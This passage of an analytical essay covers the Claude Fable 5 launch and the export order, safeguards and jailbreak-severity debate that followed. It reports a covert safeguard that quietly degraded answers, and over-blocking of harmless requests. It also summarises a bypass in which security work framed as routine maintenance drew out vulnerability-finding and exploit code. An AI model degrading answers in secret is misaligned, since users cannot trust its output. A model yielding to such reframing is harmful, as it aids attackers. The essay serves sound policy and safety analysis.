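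With a wide safety margin, a developer blocks more harmless work, which creates more ways to get a blocked answer out of the model. Each of these looks like a failure of the safeguards, so Anthropic's caution made reports of trivial jailbreaks more likely.

### Restrictions that users could not see

The first dispute over Fable 5 was about a different safeguard, which worked without notifying users. Anthropic told users about every fallback for cybersecurity, biology or distillation, but not when this safeguard affected requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing the chips they run on. Willison (2026) quotes the description from the 319-page system card in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Fable 5 would answer these requests itself, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful by altering the user's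 prompt, adding steering vectors (numbers that push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction) or lightly fine-tuning the model.

Anthropic justified the safeguard by saying that recent models can speed up the development of their successors and that its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models. The company estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

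The effect on a few customers could have been much larger than that average. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations produced 0.1% of the traffic, Anthropic would have weakened about 30% of the answers they received. If they were heavy users who produced 3% of the traffic, the share would have been about 1%. Anthropic's figures do not show which case is closer to the truth.

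Researchers objected within hours, including some who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collects their complaints:

- Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access for his work in an underhand way.
- Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolies.
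- Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would go on using its best model for its own AI research while hindering everyone else's.
- Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, feared that the rule would hold back medical research that relies on new AI methods.

Howard's point is hard to rebut if the aim was to slow AI development, since Anthropic did not propose to slow its own. But the secrecy was a problem whatever the motive. A user who gets a poor answer can normally rephrase the question, check the result or try another tool. If the developer may have made the answer worse on purpose, the user cannot tell a mistake from a restriction, and may waste weeks on an experiment based on bad advice. Users also have reason to doubt answers in the other 99.97% of traffic, because nobody outside the company knows which requests the safeguard affects.

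On 10 June, a day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces its explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so the developer has to make it robust, which takes time. Anthropic said it had chosen an invisible safeguard, which can be narrower, so that it could release the model quickly with few false positives.

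The explanation is plausible, since anyone searching for a jailbreak learns from each refusal. But the concealment also kept this information from honest users. Flagged requests now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and programmers who use the model through their own software are told the reason for the refusal. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives as a result. It kept the restriction itself, which Willison thought it should have dropped.

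### The order of 12 June

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers described getting past Fable 5's safeguards. By the next morning at least five other companies had called too, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and offers Anthropic's models to cloud customers, so it had little obvious reason to harm the launch. An Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company about security risks.

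Officials say they spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Anthropic did not comply, and at 5:21 p.m. it received an order that barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using either model.

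American export rules treat giving a technology to a foreigner as an export, even if that person is in the United States. The order therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Older Claude models kept working.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence. An essay in the Harvard Law Review calls it a secret letter issued without warning, and points out that the law has not settled whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends a prompt and receives a reply. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that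 the law did not require them to. In a letter of 18 June, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), lawmakers had asked what principled distinction the department was drawing between one advanced model and another.

An official told Axios anonymously that other models did not threaten national security because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set, and that anything at that level would have to go through the administration. A person familiar with the matter called this a "de-facto licensing regime".

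Officials complained as much about Anthropic's attitude as about the flaw. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official says the company did not take the request to fix the problem seriously enough. Several sources add that the government had told Anthropic the release would be the first test of an executive order, signed by President Trump on 2 June, that asks companies to show the government new models before release. People close to Anthropic dispute much of this. They say the company had told the government about the launch several times without hearing an objection, and that it never refused to fix anything.

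Senator Mark Warner suspected another motive. He told CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, that the administration had often been willing to weaken export controls and had made "no secret of its hostility toward Anthropic". The administration and Anthropic were already in court over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. Warner's suspicion is reasonable, but the administration may still have been right about a flaw in Anthropic's product.

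### How serious the bypass was

The most detailed public description of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, whom Anthropic had asked to review it. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. Her account, *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, describes tests on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code with deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems but did closely related work when the researchers presented the task as ordinary maintenance. Anthropic later confirmed that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

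According to Fox Business, officials believed the workaround had unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic's own tests suggest otherwise. Three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

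Moussouris argued that the researchers had not bypassed anything. Defenders need a model that can find flaws, repair them and check the repair, and she thought removing this ability would make the model worse at defence. She had seen similar rules go wrong before. In 2013 an international agreement on export controls described "intrusion software" so broadly that it also covered people responding to attacks, and she spent years helping to renegotiate it.

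Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter against the order. About 100 security professionals signed it, including staff from Nvidia, Google and Adobe. According to Kahn, they accepted that Mythos-class models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but denied that the models were unique. The letter is good evidence of what defenders need but weaker evidence about the report, because Moussouris says her fellow signatories had not read the report.

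Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* gives the best argument for the government's side. Anthropic itself had decided that a version without the safeguards was too dangerous to release to the public. If people could easily bypass those safeguards, Fable 5 might pose the kind of risk that would justify intervention with any other technology.

Anthropic's comparison did not test whether that condition held. The company showed that weaker models could find the flaws in Amazon's report, but known and planted flaws may be fairly easy to find. The worry was that the same technique would also work on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can detect. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. That is true of the results in the report, but they do not rule out that the technique would expose such an ability on harder code.

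The demonstration code also fits poorly with Anthropic's description of the episode as a minor jailbreak involving only routine defensive work, because Anthropic's own list puts writing exploits in the high-risk category. The harm was probably small, because Haiku 4.5 could write the same code, but the safeguards had let through a kind of output they were supposed to stop.

Even so, the public evidence is much closer to Moussouris's account than to the claim that the bypass opened Mythos's full abilities. The officials quoted in the press offered no technical support for that claim. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, releases of new frontier models would essentially stop. This follows from the record of other models, since testers keep finding narrow jailbreaks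 in all of them. Anthropic does want the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

### The return and the stricter classifier

On 26 June the government relaxed the order to let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, security teams at organisations without approval had spent more than two weeks without either model.

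Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, attached conditions to lifting the restrictions. Reuters journalists Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, who saw his letter, report that Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. The Commerce Department did not explain which change had satisfied it, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

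The main technical change was a new classifier targeting the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, and that any answers it misses may contain too little detail to help an attacker. But an attacker can try more than once, and the figure covers only that technique. Anthropic has not published a block rate for variations on it. OpenAI's safeguards against shared jailbreak prompts in 2023 worked well on familiar wordings but much less well on new ones.

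Anthropic admits that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gives no number. Moussouris replied in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that defenders do this kind of work every day. She had predicted that any repair would make the model less useful to defenders, and this one did, although it also blocked the technique. Large organisations may qualify for Mythos 5, but she expects that most organisations that need help never will. They get Opus 4.8 whenever the classifier flags a request, while attackers can use a foreign or open model.

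There is more evidence on Fable 5's safeguards in general than on the new classifier. Anthropic announced all the results in the table, including those from outside testers.

| Test | Who ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours | Outside researchers | No universal jailbreak |
| Single harmful requests, plain and with 30 public jailbreak techniques | An unnamed outside partner | Fable 5 complied with none |
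| Brief testing before launch | UK AI Security Institute | Progress towards a universal jailbreak |
| Test of the old and new safeguards | CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre | Judged "extraordinarily strong" |

The British result is the least comfortable for Anthropic. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington security think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's own model card to report that the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours. Within days, the institute had extended it to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Anthropic could still say at the end of June that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak, but the institute's specialists had made some progress towards one in very little time.

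CAISI's verdict also covers the original safeguards, whose supposed weakness had led another part of the same department to issue the export order. Outsiders cannot check the verdict. According to the Center for AI Safety, officials had reportedly told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had argued about Amazon's report without a common measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with its Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each step up should mean a problem several times more serious. The level depends on four axes:

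- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work.
- *Breadth* is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on a single flaw scores 0.
- *Ease of weaponisation* is how little effort, and how little skill with language models, an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
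- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique in the first place.

The scorer adds up the four scores, and the total sets a provisional level. The scorer may not lower this level but may raise it, for example if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if the developer has no quick way to fix it. If the capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

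Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high and the jailbreak serious. A jailbreak that produced the same result today would have a gain of 0, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

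This is a sensible way to measure what one jailbreak adds, but the score depends almost entirely on the choice of baseline. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, Amazon's technique would score 0 for capability gain and be rated CJS-0, even though it took little skill to use. An official who compared Fable 5 with different models, or on harder code, might assign a much higher level based on the same report.

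The baseline depends on what counts as "available". A weaker model may find a flaw only once in 50 attempts, or only with an expert guiding it, and the scorer has to decide whether that is enough. Competitors can also lower each other's scores. If two companies release models with the same weakness, each can cite the other's model as proof that a jailbreak of its own adds nothing. Neither company would then have a serious jailbreak on record, even though attackers would have gained a new ability. As open models improve, the same behaviour will score lower every year, even if the total danger is rising.

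The same technique can qualify for both the full score and 0 on the discoverability axis. The full score is for a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public, and 0 is for one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. Amazon's technique arguably fitted both descriptions, since it was simple and only a few people had seen the report. A cautious scorer would give more weight to the simplicity, because a stranger could think of the same technique without seeing the report.

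Adding the scores also lets a high score on one axis make up for a low score on another. A technique that gives a great advantage on one narrow task could get the same total as one that gives a slight advantage on many. The scorer can raise the level to deal with such cases, but the result then depends on the scorer's judgement.

That matters because the draft does not assign the scoring to an independent body. A developer that rates jailbreaks of its own model has an interest in low scores, and the floor offers little protection if it also chose the numbers that produced the floor. Anthropic's partners have interests of their own too. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, and Google and Microsoft develop or sell competing models.

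CNAS proposes that two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, take on the task. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and judge it on four axes. Three of these (universality, unlocks and diffusion) roughly match Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, depth, has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's draft. It separates jailbreaks that work for a single reply from those that last through a long conversation or a long agentic task. This is a useful addition because a serious cyberattack takes many steps.

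A government scorer could have compelled tests and compared models before anyone shut one down. But the administration that would have done the scoring was also Anthropic's opponent in court. Either kind of scorer would be easier to trust if it published the evidence behind each score without revealing the bypass technique.

### Loosening from August

Anthropic loosened the biology restrictions first. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a new classifier, released on 7 August, cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Anthropic had revised the classifier's written list of permitted and forbidden content with advice from internal and external experts.

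Ordinary users asking about their symptoms, laboratory results or homework gained the most, along with doctors and nurses with clinical questions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecule design still trigger a fallback from Fable 5, now to the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic concedes that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. The remaining fallbacks therefore mostly affect specialists, and the company has since introduced a verification programme for them.

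The 85% fall measures convenience and is weak evidence about safety. The starting point was also extreme, since Anthropic had blocked almost all biology at launch. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches dangerous and dual-use research, but it did not publish the share of harmful requests that get through. Some loosening was possible without added risk, because blocking a question about a blood test does not make anyone safer.

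The cybersecurity rules changed in September with Claude Fable 5.1, which lets ordinary users look for vulnerabilities in source code. In the model's system card, Anthropic reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though the classifiers still trigger more often than those on Opus 5. Anthropic also says it chose a wider safety margin because the new model is more capable at cyberattacks.

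A better classifier can combine a wider margin with fewer false positives by blocking more borderline cases while stopping fewer debugging sessions. The system card counts only uses that the classifier "is not intended to block" as false positives, so a harmless request that Anthropic blocks on purpose, as a precaution, may not count.

Anthropic also found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Critical is the highest level on its proposed scale, so this finding does not rule out less severe jailbreaks.

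Allowing users to search for vulnerabilities partly meets the June requests from Moussouris and the open letter. It also reverses part of the tightening that followed the export order, within about two months of the model's return. Lutnick's letter still allows the department to bring back the licence requirement.

Anthropic has begun to offer the results of Mythos 5's work to defenders who do not qualify for direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that the risk is greatest when a user can talk to the model and steer it. Someone who receives only a finished patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to do so. This also avoids many false positives, because there is no need to infer the purpose of each request. But defenders cannot ask the model their own questions, which may be what an investigator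 needs most during an attack.
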